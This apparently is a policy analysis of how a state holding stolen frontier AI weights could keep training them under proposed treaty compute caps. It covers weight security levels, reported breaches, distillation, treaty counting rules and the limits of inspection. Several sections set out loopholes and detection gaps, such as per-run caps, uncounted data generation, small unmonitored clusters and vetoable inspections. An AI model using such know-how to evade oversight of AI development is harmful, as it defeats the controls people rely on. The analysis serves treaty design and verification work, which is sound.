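# Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning on Stolen AI Model Weights Under a Treaty Compute Cap

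## Background: stolen weights, post-training and proposed compute caps

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its job better, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and train it further. Some proposed international agreements on AI would cap the computation that anyone may spend on training. Such a cap would heavily restrict a developer starting from nothing, but it would restrict a state that has stolen a leading model's weights less, because that state starts where the original developer's training stopped. How much further the state could improve the model under the cap, and whether its copy could overtake the original, depends on several quantities that an assessor can estimate separately.

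### What a thief has and what it lacks

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research institute RAND, explains that a thief would want the weights more than anything else on an AI company's computers because they are the product of its spending on chips, data and better methods. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone reproducing such weights from scratch would have to pay for all of that again. Running a copy takes only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout that determines how the weights combine. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, and three words make about four tokens), so a thousand dollars buys at least 150 million words of output. RAND considers the architecture harder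 to keep secret than the weights.

Retraining doesn't require anything more from the developer either, because the arithmetic is the same no matter who produced the starting weights. A training program runs the model on some data, computes how each weight should change, and overwrites the old values with the new ones.

Holding a copy of a model's weights is also very different from having access to a model that someone else runs. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labeling firms used models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had taken a copy, Anthropic could not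 have stopped them from using it by cutting off their access.

The weights file does not contain the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques and design knowledge as scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, so a thief generally cannot steal them as one digital item. A state that wants to train a stolen model further therefore needs its own methods, training tasks and engineers, and a weak team may get little out of even an excellent model.

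In this report, the *source model* is the developer's model as it was when the thief copied its weights. The *stolen model* is the copy, including any version the thief has trained further.

### Pretraining, post-training and scaffolding

*Pretraining* is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Given "water boils at a lower temperature at high", it should rate "altitude" as a likely next word, and if it does not, the training program nudges the weights until it does. Trillions of such predictions give the model broad knowledge of language, facts and code, but do not by themselves make it good at following instructions.

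*Post-training* covers all later training that changes the weights, and two kinds matter most here. In *supervised fine-tuning*, trainers show the model examples of the work they want. They might collect ten thousand questions about turbine maintenance, each answered by an experienced engineer, and train the model to produce similar answers. The method needs good answers to train on, so it works best where somebody can already do the task well.

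*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no worked answers. The model tries tasks, something scores each *attempt* (one complete try, called a rollout in the technical literature), and the training program adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. For example, if the model writes sixteen repairs for a faulty program and three pass the program's tests, training makes repairs like those three more likely. A score that a program can compute reliably, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof checks, is a *verifiable reward*. Because the model is not imitating anyone's answers, RL can in principle make it better than the people and models it learned from. RL is therefore the most obvious way to surpass the source model, at least on tasks that can be graded.

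*Scaffolding* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated tries without changing its weights. If the turbine model is connected to a database of sensor readings and a file for its notes, it can check a diagnosis against the readings and start over when the two disagree. It may then solve cases that it would get wrong in a single pass. This improvement involves no training, so a limit on training compute does not restrict it.

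A *derivative* is a model made by taking weights that someone else produced or released and training them further. A stolen model becomes a derivative as soon as the thief trains it. Most publicly known derivatives are legal, since many developers publish their weights for others to build on. These legal derivatives provide much of the public evidence about what a thief could achieve.

### Why treaty proposals limit training compute

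Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*, that a training run uses. A *compute cap* is a treaty limit on that total. It appeals to treaty drafters because they can apply it before a run begins. An inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips a developer will use, their speed and how long they will run, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

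The other attraction is that chips are physical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that it controls hardware because software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Most AI chips come from one designer, NVIDIA, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only ASML makes. A large cluster also needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, all of which are hard to hide. Weights are easier to smuggle. RAND puts the largest models at terabytes of storage, which is enough to slow a theft over a network but still fits on a few ordinary drives.

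Such caps are proposals. MIRI's proposed text would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP and any training above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI offers it as an example of what an agreement could look like and does not expect states to adopt it without earlier steps. It sketches a path in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only then start negotiating limits on training. MIRI presents all of these steps as still to come. Any particular cap is therefore hypothetical, which is a reason for an assessor to work with several.

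Theft matters to a cap because the thief gets the result of a large training run without doing the training. The running example here is a stolen model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token, which in many designs are only part of the total) and 5×10^25 FLOP of original training. A cap of 10^23 FLOP is one five-hundredth of that. A state that trains from scratch under this cap ends up with a far weaker model than the stolen one. If it starts from the stolen weights instead, it can add 10^23 FLOP to the original 5×10^25, provided that the cap counts only new training.

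A cap of 10^25 FLOP allows additional training equal to a fifth of the compute used to train the original model. At 10^27 FLOP, the allowance is twenty times the original, and a state with enough chips could train such a model itself many times over. Stolen weights therefore provide the largest advantage, relative to what the rules allow, under the strictest caps. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so many models would be worth stealing by this measure.

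### How well developers protect weights

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and cataloged 38 ways to attack model weights. Attackers had already used the great majority of these against other systems. RAND used this work to define five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker, and these levels have become the common standard.

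| Level | Attackers whom a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who strike at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
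| 5 | The most capable states in most of the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is the one that matters for a treaty, because it separates defending against criminals from defending against governments. It is also expensive. RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, and in 2024 RAND judged level 5 unattainable with existing products. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in a first revision in 2026, is an attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for datacenters. The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the bottom of the scale than the top. Some thought level 3 measures would hold against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

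On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). It applies to the companies and not to particular models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

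Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, but not to the conclusion about states. In its own risk report of August 2026, as Faisal recounts, Anthropic placed state attackers who use novel methods outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop them. The gap will not close quickly either. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach, and Mehta notes that such measures could slow the development of new models. For planning purposes, an assessor should assume that a leading cyber power that badly wants a frontier model's weights has a good chance of getting them.

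### Leaks, break-ins and distillation

By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to a government. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were not working for a state, and Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes the effort as part of a bug-hunting program. If a small team can break in, a large intelligence service presumably can too, although stealing a model's weights takes more than gaining access to a company's systems.

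None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state, but the lack of a publicly confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted knew of attacks by well-resourced states and reported that the vast majority had never become public.

The best-documented accusation against foreign developers concerns distillation rather than weight theft. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

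*Distillation* means collecting a stronger model's answers to questions and training another model to produce similar ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept that the technique has legitimate uses, but they object to scale, evasion and breach of the developers' terms of use. RAND's catalog of attacks on weights includes distillation alongside outright theft, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Distillation and weight theft are very different under a compute cap. A distiller copies some of a model's behavior into another model, and the compute used to pretrain that other model must be counted against the cap. A thief gets weights that are already pretrained, with all the model's abilities, including those nobody thought to ask about. A thief could also distill, by copying one company's weights and then training the copy on answers from another company's newer model, which would make the two harder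 to tell apart in practice.

### Better than the source model in what sense?

A claim that a stolen model has gone "past" its source can mean three things, and an assessor needs a separate answer to each.

The easiest goal is a model that is better than the source model at one task. The thief can spend its whole compute budget on a single skill, such as finding errors in chip designs, and accept that the model gets worse at translation or law.

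To count as generally better, the stolen model has to improve on a wide range of tasks, including many that the thief never trained it on, without getting seriously worse at others. A high score on the thief's chosen task is poor evidence of general improvement.

One test of a stolen model that has been trained further is whether it is better than its developer's newest model. That standard rises every month because the developer keeps working after the theft, and outsiders may not be able to see it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger system called Model 2, which it used heavily in-house for coding and generating data and did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

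The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends heavily on the measure. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic also used heavily for its own work. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) equates that lead with about a month of progress but suspects that it understates the difference. A state that had copied Mythos 5 that July and improved it would have been competing with Model 2, which the public did not learn about until August.

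## What the proposed caps count and what inspectors can see

A compute cap restrains a thief only if the thief's training counts toward the cap and inspectors can check the total, and it is uncertain whether either condition holds for post-training.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and don't specify compute limits. The other four, all from 2025, do: MIRI's draft agreement, published in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues); a plan for a global "pause button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues); and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The table gives their limits. An H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip used as the usual unit for measuring clusters.

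| Proposal | Bans training above | Bans post-training above | Requires monitoring or a license above | Bans computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s | No limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No separate limit | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | No number, but a license for changes that increase capability | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
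| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | No separate limit | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The speed limits make the two loosest proposals stricter than they look. A cluster would need just over three years to perform 10^27 operations at Miotti's maximum speed and about four months at Aguirre's.

Only Scher and colleagues set a numerical limit on post-training. Miotti's proposal requires someone to judge whether a change makes a model more capable, which is hard to do before training. The other two proposals limit post-training only if their general caps cover further training of an existing model.

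### The clause on existing models

The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow ten times as much compute for training a new model as for improving an old one. The lower limit is meant to stop people from heavily modifying models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those weights were free to download, so no treaty could stop people from using them. To cover these models, the draft defines post-training to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force".

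MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that people may keep using models from before the agreement, however much compute went into them, and may post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. MIRI argues at some length for its limits of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP but gives no calculation for 10^23.

The clause depends on when the model was created, not on who holds a copy or how they got it. A stolen copy of a model that predates the agreement would therefore get the same allowance as a model that anyone can download, and the 5×10^25 FLOP that the developer used on the example model would not count against the thief.

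Reporting rules would make it hard to use the full allowance on stolen weights. Under the draft, a state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and provide all of the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body can demand copies of the model during and after training. A state that had stolen an American company's weights would be unlikely to want to show them to an American inspector. To obey the training rules without exposing the theft, it would have to keep each run below 10^22 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the compute used in the example model's original training.

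This safeguard depends on how the text is worded. Another version, *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same caps, but 30 days of silence from the authority counts as approval.

### One run or a model's whole history

The draft prohibits "any post-training run exceeding the Strict Post-training Threshold", so the limit applies to each run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and list pretraining, fine-tuning and RL among the examples. They do not say where one run ends and the next begins. Under a literal reading, a state could train the same weights repeatedly, each time up to the limit.

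The list of examples gives some support to a stricter reading, because it also includes large hyperparameter searches, in which developers train a model many times with different settings to find the best ones. If a whole search counts as one run, a series of connected post-training runs could too. The draft lets the technical body propose changes to definitions, which could settle the question, but the United States and China could each veto them.

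For the example model, the choice of counting rule matters more than the choice of cap:

| What the treaty counts | Further training under a cap of 10^23 FLOP | Under 10^25 FLOP | Under 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 10^23 per run, with no limit on runs | 10^25 per run, with no limit on runs | 10^27 per run, with no limit on runs |
| All training after the agreement | 10^23 in total | 10^25 in total | 10^27 in total |
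| All training since the model's creation | None, because the model is already at 500 times the cap | None, because the model is already at 5 times the cap | 9.5×10^26 in total |

In principle, counting a model's whole training history would remove the thief's advantage under the two lower caps. It would also stop everyone else from fine-tuning large models that are already public, which MIRI deliberately allows in its clause.

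European law already counts training compute cumulatively. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Crossing that threshold gives the developer extra duties but does not ban the model.

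AI researchers also count training compute in more than one way. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) plots its results against all training compute in one chart and excludes the shared pretraining in another. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a treaty has to specify which one it uses.

A cumulative total also needs records that connect one run to the next. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system in which secure hardware logs the operations that AI chips perform. The log also has to account for data that comes in from outside, because earlier computing may have produced it. The paper proposes logging the size of each outside dataset and a hash, a short digital fingerprint of its contents. A log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes. This could work well for a model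 trained entirely on monitored chips, but a stolen model was pretrained on the developer's chips, so the thief's log would begin with a large file of unknown history.

### Attempts and training data

Producing a model's attempts during RL takes a lot of computing but changes no weights. Do these operations count?

Under the draft treaty, the operations used to generate outputs during RL probably count toward the cap, because the treaty names RL as a kind of training run and measures a run by "the number of mathematical operations done". But a state could argue that only the weight updates should count because only they optimize the model, and the text does not explicitly rule this out.

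Researchers tend to use the broader count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for producing attempts, evaluating them with a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model over a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. A treaty that counted only the updates would therefore miss about 40% of the total. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* also counts the compute used to generate responses.

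Training data raises a harder problem, because the FLOP spent generating it would not count toward the cap. Suppose one model writes a million worked solutions and a developer later fine-tunes another model on them. Writing the solutions is a separate process that optimizes no weights, so it falls outside the draft's definition of a training run. Scher and colleagues do mention data generation as one of the methods for creating frontier models, so runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods of generating data.

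Here, too, the EU counts more. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos cite, includes both fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the cumulative total. The omission could matter a great deal, since Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model, for instance as a teacher for a new one, can cut training compute by up to about 90%. This figure is rough because, as they note, the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings.

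Scher and colleagues are more careful about numerical precision. Their draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore uses as much of a developer's allowance as a 16-bit one, even though chips can perform the less precise arithmetic faster.

### European and American rules for modified models

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025 on when a modified model becomes a new one. An annex covers how to estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

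A third of the example model's training compute is about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, so neither a 10^23 FLOP run nor a 10^25 FLOP run would reach the threshold. But if the modifier does not know how much compute the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A thief who could not estimate the original compute would therefore exceed this lower threshold with a 10^25 FLOP run.

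The one-third rule applies only to outsiders, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. When the original developer trains its own model further, the result legally remains the same model, however large the run.

American lawmakers have preferred fixed thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, is the closest legal precedent for counting all the compute used to train a model. Its threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total from the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning or RL.

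All of these laws govern who must report, test or document something, not who may train, and their thresholds are too high to help with a strict treaty. SB 1047's threshold is 300 times the draft treaty's post-training cap. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold, which would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, but that is still 7.5×10^24 FLOP for the example model. They chose 15% because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% at roughly that level. They illustrate the proposal with language models from before the recent growth of RL, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to what post-training can do now.

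### What inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping misuse of the chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Data centers of that size need heavy cooling equipment that few buildings with the same footprint have. A data center with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive to see from outside. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centers. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and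 those near that lower level are hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, whose image classifier found every facility in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this does not show smaller facilities are impossible to detect. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly judge that 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that finding 1,000 is uncertain and that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

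These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the other 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for.

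Violating the post-training cap would take far fewer chips than that. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the cap of 10^23 FLOP in little more than a day. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because they would need two years to reach the 10^24 limit for new training. But they could reach the post-training cap in only 73 days, if the model fits in their memory. MIRI concedes that even the 16-chip threshold probably isn't reliably enforceable. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for more than three years, so finishing it much sooner would require a facility that satellites can see.

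Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, whereas fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips still works when the threshold is low. However, it does nothing about chips that a state acquired before the agreement.

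Tip-offs can help with those. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. But each one needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection if it were the suspect.

### What inspectors can verify inside a known facility

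Inspectors can do much more in a declared facility, where they can install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results match. They can also restrict the connections between chips. This hinders training more than running a finished model, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data. The distinction is less clear for RL, because much of RL consists of running the model.

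Small runs are difficult to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification designed for activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. It warns that these methods do not necessarily work for anything smaller. Many verification methods rely on sampling and approximation, so a small violation can look like statistical noise. A 10^23 FLOP run would take 1,000 chips about a day, which is far below that scale. Security features inside chips, and devices that monitor the traffic between chips, might eventually cover smaller uses, but both still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state.

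Much of this work deliberately focuses on large training runs. Scher and Thiergart say they chose pretraining because its size is sometimes a proxy for risk, because policymakers already focus on it, and because it lets them explain the available verification methods clearly. Pretraining also tends to need the most compute, which makes it the easiest stage to monitor. But they expect that "substantial danger will likely originate from post-training or inference on already-trained models", which include stolen frontier models.

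## Converting a cap into training attempts and chips

To judge a cap of 10^23 FLOP, a negotiator needs to know how much training it allows. Dividing the cap by the compute used per token gives the number of tokens a thief could train on, and dividing that by the tokens in each attempt gives the number of attempts. Dividing the cap by the speed of a chip gives the total chip time, which determines how many days a site with a given number of chips would need.

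### The cost of a token

The standard estimates depend only on the model's number of active parameters, N. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, because each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP: 2N to run the model over it, 2N to trace the error back through the layers, and 2N to work out how each weight should change. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, derives the same three-to-one ratio by counting the operations for a single weight matrix. In RL the model generates a token and then trains on it, which takes about 8N FLOP in total, or 8×10^11 FLOP per token for the example model.

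This estimate leaves several things out. Many RL programs also run a frozen reference copy of the model over each attempt to keep the trained model from drifting too far, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* includes this pass in its total of 10N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts the total at 12N if the program also needs a separate pass to recompute how likely the model was to write each token. At 12N, a cap allows a third fewer attempts than the original estimate.

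Long attempts also take more compute than the 8N estimate because attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens, needs more compute as the text grows. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) accounts for this with a term that multiplies the number of layers, the width of the attention and the length of the text. If the example model had 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, this term would add about a quarter to the compute for a 20,000-token attempt, but at 500,000 tokens it would be more than six times the 8N. Even if we halve the term, since early tokens have less text before them, the 500,000-token attempt takes over four times the compute that 8N alone would give. Some newer models apply attention to only part of the text and need much less compute for it.

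The estimate can also be too high. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, comparing them gives no training signal, so many programs drop the whole group before training. A dropped attempt uses only 2N FLOP per token. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, generation accounted for 89% of the FLOP, counting the text the agent read as well as what it wrote, and a treaty that counted only weight updates would have missed that share. The whole run averaged a little over 2N FLOP per token.

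So 8N is a reasonable middle figure, but in some cases it will probably be too high or too low by a factor of three or four.

### What each cap buys

The table applies 8N to the example model. A 20,000-token attempt might be a long solution to a math problem, and a 500,000-token attempt might be a hard programming job with many rounds of testing.

| | Cap of 10^23 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
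|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with original training | 0.2% | 20% | 20 times |
| Tokens | 125 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1,250 trillion |
| Attempts of 20,000 tokens | 6 million | 625 million | 62.5 billion |
| Attempts of 500,000 tokens | 250,000 | 25 million | 2.5 billion |
| Short tasks, at 16 attempts each | 390,000 | 39 million | 3.9 billion |
| Long tasks, at 16 attempts each | 16,000 | 1.6 million | 156 million |

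RL needs several attempts per task because it learns from the differences between them. Sixteen is a common choice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used it, and so did DeepSeek when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

Even 0.2% of the original training compute is enough for a lot of RL if the attempts are short. R1-Zero's whole RL run consisted of 5.3 million attempts, by Thinking Machines' count, and the strictest cap would allow the example model slightly more than that. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger run, with over 100 million attempts by a model with 23.4 billion active parameters. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the example model could make six times as many attempts as Beam if they were short, or a quarter as many if they were long.

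A cap allows fewer attempts when the model is larger or the task is longer. Lengthening each attempt from 20,000 to 500,000 tokens divides the number of attempts by 25. A stolen model with a trillion active parameters would get a tenth as many attempts as the example model, so under the strictest cap it could make 25,000 long attempts, enough for about 1,600 tasks.

The tasks in the table can include repeats. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on a set of about 53,000 math problems. For the example model, 390,000 short tasks would be about seven passes through that set. A budget of 10^25 FLOP would allow more than 700 passes, so a thief would probably run short of useful tasks long before running out of FLOP.

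Supervised fine-tuning takes 6N FLOP per token, so 10^23 FLOP covers 167 billion tokens of worked answers. Ten thousand answers about turbines, at a thousand tokens each, would use less than a ten-thousandth of that. None of the three caps seriously limits this kind of fine-tuning.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

The usual figure for an H100's top speed is 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, which *Planner-R1* (2025) uses, or roughly 10^15. Real jobs never reach the top speed, and a common assumption for pretraining is 40% of it. At that rate, 4×10^14 FLOP per second, one chip needs about 70,000 hours to perform 10^23 FLOP. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero's RL, which they put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. The H800 is the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China.

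| Cap | H100-hours at 40% of top speed | Time for 10,000 H100s at 40% | Time for 10,000 H100s at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 7 hours | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 29 days | 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 700 million | 8 years | 32 years |

MIRI estimates that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach the post-training cap in 73 days, assuming the chips run at nearly full speed. At 40% of full speed, the cluster would take six months, and at 10%, which may be more realistic for RL, it would take two years.

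### Why RL leaves chips idle

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Generating many attempts at once helps because they share each read of the weights. Training is more efficient because the chip can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together, so arithmetic usually limits the speed.

The sharing breaks down near the end of each batch, when only a few long attempts are still running. In one experiment in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), each chip's throughput fell from 13.7 trillion to 0.11 trillion FLOP per second. Chips also sit idle while the model waits for an outside tool, such as a search engine, to respond, as *JigsawRL* (2026) shows for agent training.

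Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, measured the loss on two kinds of task and several types of chip. Idle and half-empty chips wasted 17 to 40% of the chip time in each step, so the runs reached only 57 to 83% of the speed the same chips could achieve with full batches. Even that speed is well below the manufacturer's figure. The team made runs up to 36% faster by starting to train on finished attempts while the slow ones continued. Others, including Khatri and colleagues, keep generating attempts with slightly outdated weights so that neither generation nor training has to wait.

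Even with that method, speeds can be far below 40%. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for RL, describes training GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 40 billion active parameters, on 64 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Each step trained on 64 attempts of at most 65,536 tokens and typically took 263 seconds. If every attempt had run to the limit, the 8N formula would give about 8×10^13 FLOP per second for each chip. That is 8% of an H100's top speed, and a GB300 is considerably faster. This was a demonstration on a cluster barely large enough for the model, so a well-equipped state should do better, but assessors can sensibly use 10% as a slow case.

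Adding chips does not always make training faster. In *RL in the Wild* (2025), generating a batch of attempts at a search task took 586 seconds on 128 chips and 492 seconds on 64. In the training stage of a math task, 128 chips took one and a half times as long as 32 because they spent so much time exchanging data.

Idle time delays a thief but uses none of the FLOP allowance. It also means that an inspector who knows only how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate little more than an upper limit on the FLOP. Reflection used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. The same number of H100s at 40% utilization would have performed 10^25 FLOP in that time. By the 8N formula, 100 million attempts by Reflection's model would have had to average more than 500,000 tokens each to reach that total. At 20,000 tokens each, they come to about 4×10^23 FLOP.

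### Memory and the smallest workable cluster

The FLOP formulas use only active parameters, but the cluster has to store all the model's parameters. Reflection's model, for example, has 501 billion parameters in total, more than twenty times as many as it uses for any one token. So an assessor who knows only that a stolen model has 100 billion active parameters cannot tell how much memory it needs.

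Full training also takes several times as much memory as running the model. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight and two running averages that guide its updates. RadixArk puts this "optimizer state" at 12 bytes per parameter, and the working copy of the weights adds 2 bytes at 16-bit precision. If the example model uses all its parameters for every token, the total is 1.4 terabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need 18 of them before counting the training data or intermediate results. A model that had a trillion parameters but used only as many per token as the example model would need 175 chips. It would use no more FLOP per token, and 175 chips can perform 10^23 FLOP in only about 17 days at 40% utilization, so memory may well determine how small the cluster can be.

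Chip memory is a soft limit, because a program can move data off the chips. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and RadixArk trained it on 32 of the 64 chips while the other 32 generated attempts. Each training chip's share of the optimizer state was 279 gigabytes, too much for its memory, so the software kept it on disk and loaded it in pieces, which makes updates slower.

### What low-rank adapters change

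Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition, called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the model computes with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and only the thin matrices B and A change during training. Fully training a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns adjusts 100 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter, in which B is a single column and A a single row, adjusts 20,000.

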